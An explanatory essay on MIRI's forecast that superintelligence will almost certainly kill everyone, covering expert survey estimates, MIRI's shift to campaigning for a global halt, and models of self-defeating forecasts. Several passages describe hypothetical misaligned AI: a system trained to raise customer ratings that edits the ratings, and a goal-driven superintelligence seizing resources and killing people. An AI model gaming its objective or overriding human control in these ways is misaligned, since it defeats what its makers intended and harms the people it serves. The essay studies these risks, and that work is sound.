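# Forecasts of near-certain AI doom as an argument for an international halt

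## Superintelligence, alignment and the range of expert estimates

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works to keep advanced AI from causing human extinction. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, forecast that AI will almost certainly kill everyone if companies use anything like present methods to make it far more capable than humans. They publish this forecast in the hope that it will not come true, and they want governments to agree to an internationally enforced halt to the development of superintelligence.

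Most AI researchers who have given an estimate put the risk of AI doom far below near-certainty, but few dismiss it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. More than half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome about as bad as human extinction.

### Capable systems with the wrong goals

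Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built it yet. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones.

MIRI gives several reasons to expect AI to surpass the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can sometimes give a system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal held back the evolution of larger human brains. In three days, the program AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of Go to playing better than any human.

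An older argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be clever enough to improve themselves, and that each improvement would help them find the next. He called this an "intelligence explosion", as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. AI researchers are divided about it. Grace and colleagues asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years later, and a 60% chance thirty years later.

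Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers intend and what is good for people. This is hard partly because developers train a modern AI system, adjusting its internal numbers until its output scores well, rather than writing its goal in code. A system can score well in ways its developers did not intend. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that an advanced AI system might do precisely what people told it to do, even when they had meant something else. A company that trains a system to raise its customer ratings might get one that pesters customers or edits the ratings.

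In a weak system, such failures are a nuisance that somebody fixes. Yudkowsky argues that they become deadly in a strong one, starting from two ideas that the economist Caplan (2016) quotes in a debate with him. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any intelligence can pursue almost any goal, so greater intelligence does not automatically make a machine kinder. Instrumental convergence holds that very different goals give a system the same reasons to acquire resources and remove obstacles. Yudkowsky's example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, which could turn the atoms in human bodies into paperclips without hating anyone. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but found the rest of Yudkowsky's wording of the orthogonality thesis too full of jargon to judge.

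Both ideas show that intelligence alone offers no protection. They don't show that disaster is likely, because they leave open how often training produces a dangerous goal and whether people would notice in time. AI researchers mostly accept that such a problem exists. When Grace and colleagues summarised Russell's argument for them, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems, and 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

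### MIRI from 2000 to 2021

Yudkowsky started out wanting to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. In 2000, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The founders assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, according to the strategy update that MIRI (2024) published under its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon. On that assumption, building such an AI sooner would do more good.

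Yudkowsky dropped the assumption once he looked into how one would make an AI friendly. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he dates a turning point to late 2002, when he went back to the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised what they would have done. Around 2003 the institute turned to the problem now called alignment, a term that came into use about a decade later. Yudkowsky called the problem "Friendly AI". As late as 2015, he included a disclaimer in *The Value Loading Problem* that concern about superintelligence did not imply a belief that it would come soon.

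From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mainly built a community of people interested in such questions, partly through Yudkowsky's blog posts on human reasoning, which led to the website LessWrong. It then spent several years on the mathematics of how an ideal reasoning system should behave. Soares, a former Google software engineer, was the main author of most of that research agenda.

In 2017 MIRI's leaders, who had begun to worry that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, started a second line of work and kept most of it private. They hoped to find a new technical basis for AI that people could both understand and align. It would not use gradient descent, the step-by-step numerical adjustment by which nearly all modern AI systems learn.

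In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Slow progress was part of the problem, because Soares thought the field was working to a deadline and that research which went too slowly was worth abandoning even if it might eventually succeed. He also wrote that MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals from other groups. Late in 2021, Yudkowsky wrote of the overall situation, "I don't actually see a way out through hard work alone". In 2023, MIRI shifted much of its effort to making its case to policymakers and the public.

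MIRI's failure is fairly weak evidence that alignment is out of reach, because it was a small organisation, spending a little over $7.4 million in 2020, and its unusual approach deliberately avoided the techniques behind today's systems. Its pessimism is based more on its low opinion of everybody else's approaches, a judgement with which other researchers can and do disagree.

### What a p(doom) measures

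People in the field often express such judgements as a p(doom), or "probability of doom", which is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. In 2023 the US Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a forum on AI by asking those present for their p(doom).

Two people's estimates may not be comparable, because there is no standard definition of the event or the deadline. The event may be the death of every human, or it may include a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. The deadline may be ten years or the end of the century, or there may be none. Even the estimates given by one person, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have varied widely. MIRI quotes him as telling a newspaper that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments. It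 also quotes an April 2024 statement in which he put the risk "of the existential threat" above 50%, with no deadline. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports a 2026 interview in which Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

The condition is easier to overlook. Leave aside disasters from weaker systems, and a p(doom) is the product of two other probabilities:

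P(doom) = P(superintelligence is built) × P(doom, if it is built)

Suppose one person thinks there is a 40% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century and a 95% chance that it kills everyone if they do, which multiply to 38%. Another person is sure that somebody will build it and thinks there is a 38% chance that it kills everyone. Both report the same p(doom), but the first thinks building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, while the second thinks humanity would more likely than not survive.

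MIRI's central claim is that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". This claim concerns the second factor, the chance of extinction if superintelligence is built. A successful halt would bring the first factor, the chance that it is built, towards zero without affecting the claim.

Harford, an economist and journalist, doubts that exchanging such figures is a good way to start a serious conversation. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tested vague expert predictions by defining a measurable event, setting a deadline and waiting. That method is of little use for testing whether everyone will die. Tetlock now works on a project in which AI forecasters also estimate smaller harms, whose frequency people can observe. Those forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people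 at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

### Surveys and panels

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year to take a survey, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. Each respondent was asked one of three questions about extinction.

The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, cites for comparison a 2022 forecasting tournament that included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 follow-up in which 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI examined each other's reasons. The institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its newest figures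 on catastrophe come from a survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Source | Respondents | Event | Deadline and condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI authors, 2023 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | AI authors, 2023 | Human inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | None | 10% |
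| Grace and colleagues | AI authors, 2023 | Future AI advances cause extinction or such disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Grace and colleagues | AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | "Skeptical" group, 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 0.12% |
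| Forecasting Research Institute | "Concerned" group, 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% |

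The average answers to the three questions put to AI authors were 16%, 19% and 14%, well above the medians, because a minority gave very high answers. Grace and colleagues also asked all respondents to assume that machines will one day outdo human workers at every task, and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run outcome. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and one respondent in ten gave it 25% or more. On the same question, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

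The medians in the first two rows don't fit together. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two, yet its median is 10% and the broader question's is 5%. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but many respondents seem to have had no settled estimate and to have been influenced by the wording. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. It would therefore be a mistake to read much into the difference between 5% and 10%.

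The 2026 panel has the advantage of forecasting a countable event, and it gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow case, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% in the slow case and 1% in the rapid case, and the chance of one by 2050 at 1% and 5%, respectively.

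These experts may be expecting AI to arrive too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's previous round, in which panellists forecast when most of them would agree that a commercial AI system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming it happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The median expert also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the round closed, in May, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If AI is advancing this quickly, the rapid-progress figures are more relevant.

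Some people who build these systems give even higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. His estimate is for a worse outcome than the panel's, and by a much earlier date.

MIRI's leaders give a much higher estimate than any of these. They forecast near-certain doom, which usually means a probability above 90%. The highest median in the table is 20%, from the "concerned" group of 2023, and the highest from the 2026 panel is 10%, for rapid progress. Part of the gap between MIRI and the panel arises because the panel's experts were not asked to assume superintelligence, or that its makers would still be using today's methods. They could also assume that people would react. Some of the panel's forecasters wrote that they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective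 rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, so their estimates already factor in a timely response.

Yudkowsky and Soares are trying to frighten people with a forecast before a disaster does. This might work, but it might also convince people that there is nothing left to do, so announcing near-certain doom could either lower or raise the chance of doom.

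## What MIRI's leaders have said since 2022

Yudkowsky used to doubt that frightening people would help. In September 2021 he took questions from anonymous invited guests in an online chat, and MIRI published an edited transcript that November. When one guest asked whether it was hopeless to stir up public fear of AI research, Yudkowsky replied, "What does it buy us?" He guessed at a delay of three months, or perhaps two years, before everybody died anyway, and he thought officials might turn the fear into a reason to build powerful AI before their rivals did. He also had no hope of a worldwide halt. He had written fiction about a world that stopped all progress in its computing industry, but he said "Earth was never going to go down that route".

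Eighteen months later he called for a worldwide halt in TIME magazine. His view of humanity's chances had barely changed, but he had become more hopeful about how ordinary people would react.

### "Death with Dignity"

The chat was one of several long exchanges in which MIRI tried to explain its pessimism to other alignment researchers. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) was the last in the series and includes comments from Soares and others.

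On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post on LessWrong titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment "or even try very hard", and that since humanity could not survive, people should help it die with slightly more dignity. He was addressing the problem that people who think the chance of survival is close to zero see little point in doubling it.

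His answer was to measure effort on a different scale. He defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, then

log odds (in bits) = log₂(p / (1 − p))

and each extra bit doubles the odds. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance, which is odds of 1 to 99. A project that doubles the odds, to 2 to 99, raises the chance to about 2%. If the chance were 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, doubling the odds would raise it to 67%. The gain is 1 percentage point in one case and 17 in the other, but both projects are worth one bit. Bits also add up. Seven doublings would turn odds of 1 to 99 into 128 to 99, a 56% chance of survival.

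The scale also lets people who disagree about how likely doom is agree on the value of a piece of work. A research success might cut one person's p(doom) from 20% to 10% and another's from 99% to 98%, which roughly doubles the odds of survival in both cases.

Maximising the log odds of survival can lead to bad decisions, though. Suppose a gamble leaves humanity with either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, each equally likely. Overall that is a 0.55% chance, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5% chance. Somebody maximising average log odds would still choose the guaranteed 0.5%, because the drop to 0.1% lowers the average more than the rise to 1% raises it. Log odds make more sense as a way to keep people working than as a replacement for the chance of survival itself.

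Yudkowsky also had a practical reason to want people to keep working. He expected to be wrong about many things, and one of those mistakes might mean that alignment was easier than he thought. Humanity could benefit from that only if serious people were still working on the problem realistically. He warned them against picking one lucky assumption and planning as though it were true, because people who do this tend to do it again, and soon their plans have little to do with reality.

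The date confused readers. At the end of the post, an imaginary reader asks whether it is all an April Fools' joke, and Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!" In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, a MIRI staff member later explained that only the title and this answer were jokes. The staff member wrote that MIRI had not adopted a "Death with Dignity" strategy, had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to think in these terms. Figures such as "0%" were not strictly literal, the staff member added, but the post otherwise gave Yudkowsky's honest views.

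Yudkowsky included the joke to give readers who might otherwise panic an easy way to avoid taking the post seriously. It was an odd choice in a post that argued for speaking plainly. Other readers believed he meant it and disliked the framing, including Jeffrey Ladish, who called it demotivating in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*.

### *AGI Ruin*

Two months later Yudkowsky published his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which he called "a poorly organized list of individual rants". In 43 numbered points, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the broad abilities of a human, will kill everyone. He wrote it for people who already knew the basic arguments.

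In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would accept a powerful AGI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought nearly all of the difficulty lay in getting the chance of killing everybody below near-certainty. He believed alignment was possible, and wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, humanity could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without one, he argued, researchers had to succeed before a deadline and on the first attempt that mattered, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

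Yudkowsky did not think a halt was achievable, though the argument seems to support one, since more time would remove one of those two difficulties. GPUs, the chips AI companies use, were everywhere, and researchers kept publishing better methods. He estimated that within two years of the leading developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If the most powerful developers all held back, they would only postpone the deadline unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

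He thought instead that somebody would need to perform a "pivotal act", using an aligned AGI to take one very large action that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned one. His usual example was destroying all the world's GPUs, though he said he did not advocate it. Since nobody knew how to align an AGI strong enough for such a task, he saw no way out, and wrote near the end that "there's no plan."

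Soares was about as pessimistic but more patient with other people's attempts. In a 2022 post, he criticised other researchers' plans for missing the hardest part of alignment, though he also wrote that there was "dignity" in attacking other real problems. MIRI later cited another of his posts from that year, on why an amazing future requires superintelligence, when explaining that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never built superintelligence. Soares suggested that during a halt, researchers could try to improve human intelligence or emulate human brains on computers.

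### The call for a halt

In February 2023 Yudkowsky appeared on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. According to Bankless' *Full Transcript*, the hosts had planned to ask him about crypto but dropped the subject because it now seemed pointless. He told them that ChatGPT posed no danger of taking over the world, but said of more advanced AI, "I basically don't see on-model hopeful outcomes at this point", meaning that things could go well only if his understanding was wrong. He was on a kind of sabbatical, feeling burned out after twenty years of work.

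One of his more precise predictions was that superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AI systems had killed one million people. If this is right, humanity won't be frightened into action by an earlier AI disaster that kills a million people.

When a host asked why countries couldn't agree to be careful, Yudkowsky compared AI to laundry detergent. In his analogy, a large enough pile of detergent would set fire to the atmosphere, nobody can calculate how large, and smaller piles produce gold. Governments would have to control detergent in every country while people were getting rich from it. He could not see how the world would reach a ban on AI that included North Korea.

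The following month, more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky refused to sign and explained why in a TIME article titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". Business Insider reported that he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it". He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present circumstances, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

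Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wrote that governments should track every GPU sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

In the article, he explains why he came to ask for this. Friends had told him that when people outside the AI industry heard about the risk of extinction, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build AGI. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because he found it saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years.

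The next day Dwarkesh Patel, the host of another podcast, The Lunar Society, asked Yudkowsky what the article was for, since governments were unlikely to agree to such a treaty. In that episode, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky said that he had thought so too. He had assumed that the idea had no popular support, but his friends kept telling him otherwise. He seems to have been testing that assumption rather than launching a well-planned campaign.

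### From research to persuasion

MIRI turned the argument for an international halt into a campaign. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it was putting policy and communications ahead of research because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had responded better than it expected.

The first reason concerned speed as well as difficulty. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected and made them think AGI might need few further breakthroughs. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

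As evidence of the public response, MIRI pointed out that Yudkowsky's article had been the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had also signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is much better evidence than the web traffic, since people click on alarming articles for many reasons.

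MIRI wanted the halt to last until humanity understood smarter-than-human AI far better. If the major governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical controls needed to stop AI development quickly if they later decided to. MIRI wrote in the update that efforts to secure either seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan seemed even less likely to do so.

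Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, disagreed in a footnote. She accepted that public communication could help in the short term, but thought research was what MIRI did best. She wanted technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, for government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies, rather than philosophical arguments for the public. She also thought influencing the companies was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

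A reader made a different objection in the comments, arguing that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, that many of them had similar backgrounds, and that their failure was hardly overwhelming evidence that the situation was doomed.

Yudkowsky and Soares could not easily accept either objection. According to another footnote, both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence, and should make people smarter first. That would take time that only a halt could provide. The dispute over MIRI's strategy was therefore partly a dispute over its forecast, since someone with more hope for ordinary human research has less reason to stop it.

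### Advice that MIRI rejected

In May 2024 Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, published a strategy for talking to governments and the public. Its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. MIRI wanted to "shatter" rather than shift the "Overton window", the range of policies that people can propose without seeming extreme.

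Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. They told her to stay within the Overton window and to save up status and credibility instead of spending them on sounding weird. She thought they meant well and gave three reasons for ignoring them:

- Many other organisations already took the diplomatic approach. Their staff often agreed with MIRI in private, she wrote, but gave a watered-down message in public.
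- Audiences were tired of ordinary politics and could tell when someone was manipulating them.
- A request as large as MIRI's needed a message to match, and "nothing but the full unvarnished message" would move people to act on it.

MIRI accepted that, in the short term, some people might take it less seriously or stop inviting it to meetings. It hoped to keep a reputation for speaking frankly, which might be more useful later. It left others to organise protests and build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, and it hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky.

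If the claim about private agreement is true, the public debate makes MIRI look more isolated than it is. But Duleba named nobody, so outsiders can't check the claim.

In a 2025 essay, "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger", Soares extended the same advice to everyone worried about AI, arguing that they should say what they actually believe even if they work in AI policy. He said listeners notice when a speaker seems embarrassed by a concern, and react much better when the speaker treats it as obvious and sensible. This is probably true, but it applies to mistaken concerns too.

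Later that year Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn* quotes its central claim that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The claim is as stark as anything in "Death with Dignity", but it forecasts what will happen unless people stop, whereas Yudkowsky's 2022 forecast had no such condition.

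### Sincerity and intent

Since 2023, Yudkowsky and Soares have clearly intended their forecast to change policy, but that doesn't mean they chose the forecast for its effect. A doctor who wants a smoker to quit may state the true risk of lung cancer, or may lie and double it.

The best evidence that MIRI's leaders are sincere is that their pessimism came before their campaign for a halt. According to the MIRI staff member who explained the April Fools' post, the Financial Times reported in 2014 that Soares saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. In a 2021 chat, Yudkowsky was already describing humanity's position as "incredibly grim", while arguing against stirring up public fear and dismissing a halt as unrealistic. The chat was not fully private, since he had told the guests that MIRI might publish parts of it, but an inflated estimate would have served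 no purpose he believed in.

The estimates have also moved in both directions. The same staff member said that the cooperative spirit at a conference in Puerto Rico made Soares more hopeful, and that for a while he gave humanity a double-digit chance of success. Soares lowered his estimate when the politics got worse and he decided that some of the attendees were less capable than he had thought.

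Yudkowsky has also argued against strategic lying. In "Death with Dignity" an imaginary questioner suggests deceiving people about how much hope there is to gain resources. He answers that if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can no longer coordinate even with each other. The questioner's proposal was to give people false hope, but the argument applies equally to false despair. On its own this is weak evidence of his honesty, because a dishonest campaigner would also claim to be honest.

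There is better evidence that MIRI considers the effect of its wording. All three of Duleba's reasons for speaking bluntly are reasons why it should work. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Howe writes that a colleague tried out services for rapidly testing messages, and that staff who agreed on the need for a global halt disagreed surprisingly often about how to persuade people of it. None of this is dishonest, because an organisation can test which explanation people understand best without changing what it is explaining.

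MIRI's public message leaves out some of the variety of opinion within the organization. In about 2021, five of its researchers answered an internal survey and put the chance of a disastrous outcome from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five people are too few to represent the whole staff, and some may have changed their minds since, but three of the five gave estimates that were alarming without being near-certain. The book's sentence "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" states what its two authors believe, and MIRI chose to build its public campaign around their view.

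To show that Yudkowsky or Soares had exaggerated, a critic would need evidence such as a private estimate far below the public one. The record from before the campaign suggests that they were not exaggerating. It is much easier to argue that they are sincere but overconfident.

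## How a forecast can prevent what it predicts

If Yudkowsky and Soares get the halt they want, it will be hard to tell whether they were overconfident, because nobody will build superintelligence and find out what it does.

A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes the predicted event less likely, and self-fulfilling if it makes the event more likely. A public warning of AI doom could be either.

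### Comets and banks

Predictions about people can change what people do, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit. The sociologist Robert Merton explained this effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with the story of an imaginary bank. A rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, others see the queue and join it, and the bank fails within two days. Those who believed the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right, although the bank would have survived if they had ignored it.

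Some self-fulfilling forecasts are useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. Chip companies came to treat it as a schedule, because each expected to fall behind if it didn't keep up.

Merton called a forecast that helps prevent what it predicts a "suicidal prophecy", the opposite of a self-fulfilling one. His example, in a 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of deliberate action, was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become ever more concentrated and workers ever more miserable. Socialists spread the prediction, which encouraged workers to form unions, and the unions' bargaining slowed the trend. Researchers have paid much less attention to suicidal prophecies than to self-fulfilling ones. Biggs notes this neglect in *Self-Fulfilling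 Prophecies* (2011) but leaves the subject out for lack of space.

A forecast of AI doom can affect whether anyone builds a superintelligence, because that depends on companies and governments, which can react to the forecast. The forecast would probably have little effect on what a superintelligence did to people once it was built.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

An unconditional forecast, such as "everyone will die", is a claim about what will happen whatever people then decide. A conditional forecast only covers what will happen if somebody does something, as in "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".

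Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 0.9 chance that somebody builds superintelligence and a 0.95 chance of doom if they do, where 1 means certainty. The overall chance of doom is then:

0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855

A forecaster publishes this figure, governments take fright, and the chance that somebody builds superintelligence falls to 0.5:

0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475

The chance of doom has nearly halved, but it is still 0.95 if somebody builds superintelligence. A complete and permanent halt would make the unconditional forecast wrong, but the conditional one would remain untested because nobody would have built superintelligence.

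In practice a warning could affect both factors. It might persuade more researchers to work on alignment, or persuade careful developers to quit and leave the work to careless ones. Either would change the 0.95. MIRI's claim also depends on the builders using something like present methods. If somebody built a superintelligence and everyone survived, MIRI could reply that the methods had changed. The claim would be easier to test if MIRI specified in advance which changes would count.

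### Can a published forecast be accurate?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not produce accurate economic forecasts. He reasoned that any forecast with enough authority would change what people did, and so change the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount this argument in *Performative Prediction* (2023).

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in a paper about prices, and Herbert Simon did so in one about election polls, which can attract voters to the candidate in the lead or to the one behind. All three argued that a forecaster could allow for people's reaction to a forecast and publish the figure that would be right once they had reacted.

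Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which cannot affect events, from a public one, which can. Let x be the published forecast and R(x) the outcome that follows from publishing it. The forecast is accurate if

x = R(x)

Mathematicians call such an x a fixed point. At least one must exist if the outcome has upper and lower limits and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why with a drawing of a square, which has the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The forecast equals the outcome on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, must touch that diagonal.

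Suppose that publishing a doom probability of x frightens governments into restraint, and lowers the chance that somebody builds superintelligence to 0.9 − 0.6x. The chance of doom if somebody builds it stays at 0.95. The forecast is then accurate if

x = 0.95 × (0.9 − 0.6x)

x = 0.855 − 0.57x

x = 0.855 / 1.57 ≈ 0.545

Any published forecast other than 0.545 is wrong. If a forecaster publishes 0.855, which would have been correct if kept private, the resulting alarm lowers the risk to about 0.368. If the forecaster then changes the forecast to 0.368, people relax and the risk rises to about 0.645. Each further correction overshoots by less, and the forecasts settle at 0.545.

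Now suppose that the forecast makes people despair. Officials and researchers stop trying to prevent the development of superintelligence, and the chance that somebody builds it rises to 0.6 + 0.3x. The forecast is accurate if

x = 0.95 × (0.6 + 0.3x)

x = 0.57 / 0.715 ≈ 0.797

| Published chance of doom | Actual chance, if warnings cause restraint | Actual chance, if warnings cause despair |
|---|---|---|
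| 0 | 0.855 | 0.570 |
| 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.725 |
| 0.797 | 0.401 | 0.797 |
| 1 | 0.285 | 0.855 |

These numbers are all invented, and only experiments or experience could show which column is closer to the truth. But the example shows that a p(doom) published to influence people is partly a forecast of its own effect. Two forecasters who agree about how dangerous superintelligence is could still have good reason to publish different figures.

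A forecast's effect depends partly on how people respond to one another. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In the paper's model, hermits' expectations tend to be self-defeating and trackers' self-fulfilling.

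A government that would stop AI development only if its rivals did is a tracker. Its leaders have a reason to carry on if they are told that everyone is doomed because nobody will stop. A warning that a superintelligence would kill their own citizens, whoever built it, instead gives them a reason to stop and seek an agreement with their rivals.

Palacio-Vera also points out that a forecaster would have to know a great deal to find the fixed point, including how much people will believe the forecast. If governments react half as strongly, so that the chance of building is 0.9 − 0.3x, the accurate forecast rises from 0.545 to about 0.665.

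There may also be no forecast that stays accurate once published. Suppose the risk of doom is 0.95 if the AI is built, and the chance of building it is 0.9 unless governments agree to a halt, which lowers that chance to 0.1. If they agree to a halt only when the published forecast is at least 0.5, any forecast below 0.5 leads to an actual risk of 0.855, and any other forecast leads to a risk of 0.095, so no forecast is accurate. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that sometimes no accurate public prediction exists, even in otherwise well-behaved model economies.

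Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, handles such jumps by letting the forecaster choose between forecasts at random. In the treaty example, a forecaster could publish 0.49 slightly more than half the time and 0.5 otherwise. The forecasts would match the outcomes on average, though each one would be far from the risk that followed it. Perdomo proves that forecasts of this general kind are always achievable, but also that they can be useless, because they may explain none of the variation in outcomes. His method also needs many repeated cases to learn from, which a one-time event like human extinction can't provide.

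### The temptation to exaggerate

An exaggerated forecast may be safer than an accurate one. If warnings cause restraint, publishing the accurate figure leaves a 54.5% risk of doom, while announcing that doom is certain cuts the risk to 28.5%. A forecaster who cares more about survival than accuracy therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and that reason is stronger when warnings are more effective.

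Conditional forecasts create a similar temptation. Decision-makers may ask what would happen under each option, choose one, and never learn what the others would have led to. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that a forecaster in this position can influence the choice by misreporting. The paper is about AI systems that make predictions, but a person who dislikes an option could likewise call it fatal, and if everybody then avoided it, nobody would find out whether the forecast was right.

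Listeners can anticipate exaggeration. If they learn to halve every doom forecast they hear, announcing certain doom leaves a risk of 0.57, twice as high as when people believed it. An honest forecaster who publishes 0.545 leaves a risk of about 0.70. If listeners decide that a forecaster would announce certain doom whatever the evidence, they learn nothing from the announcement and have no reason to react to it.

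It is hard to tell whether a forecaster sincerely thinks doom is near-certain, because a liar would choose the same figure. MIRI's leaders were already pessimistic before they campaigned for a halt, which is some evidence that they are sincere.

### Jonas's rule

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people deciding about a powerful technology should give the prophecy of doom more weight than the prophecy of bliss. If decision-makers are cautious in this way, forecasters can give honest estimates and don't need to inflate their warnings.

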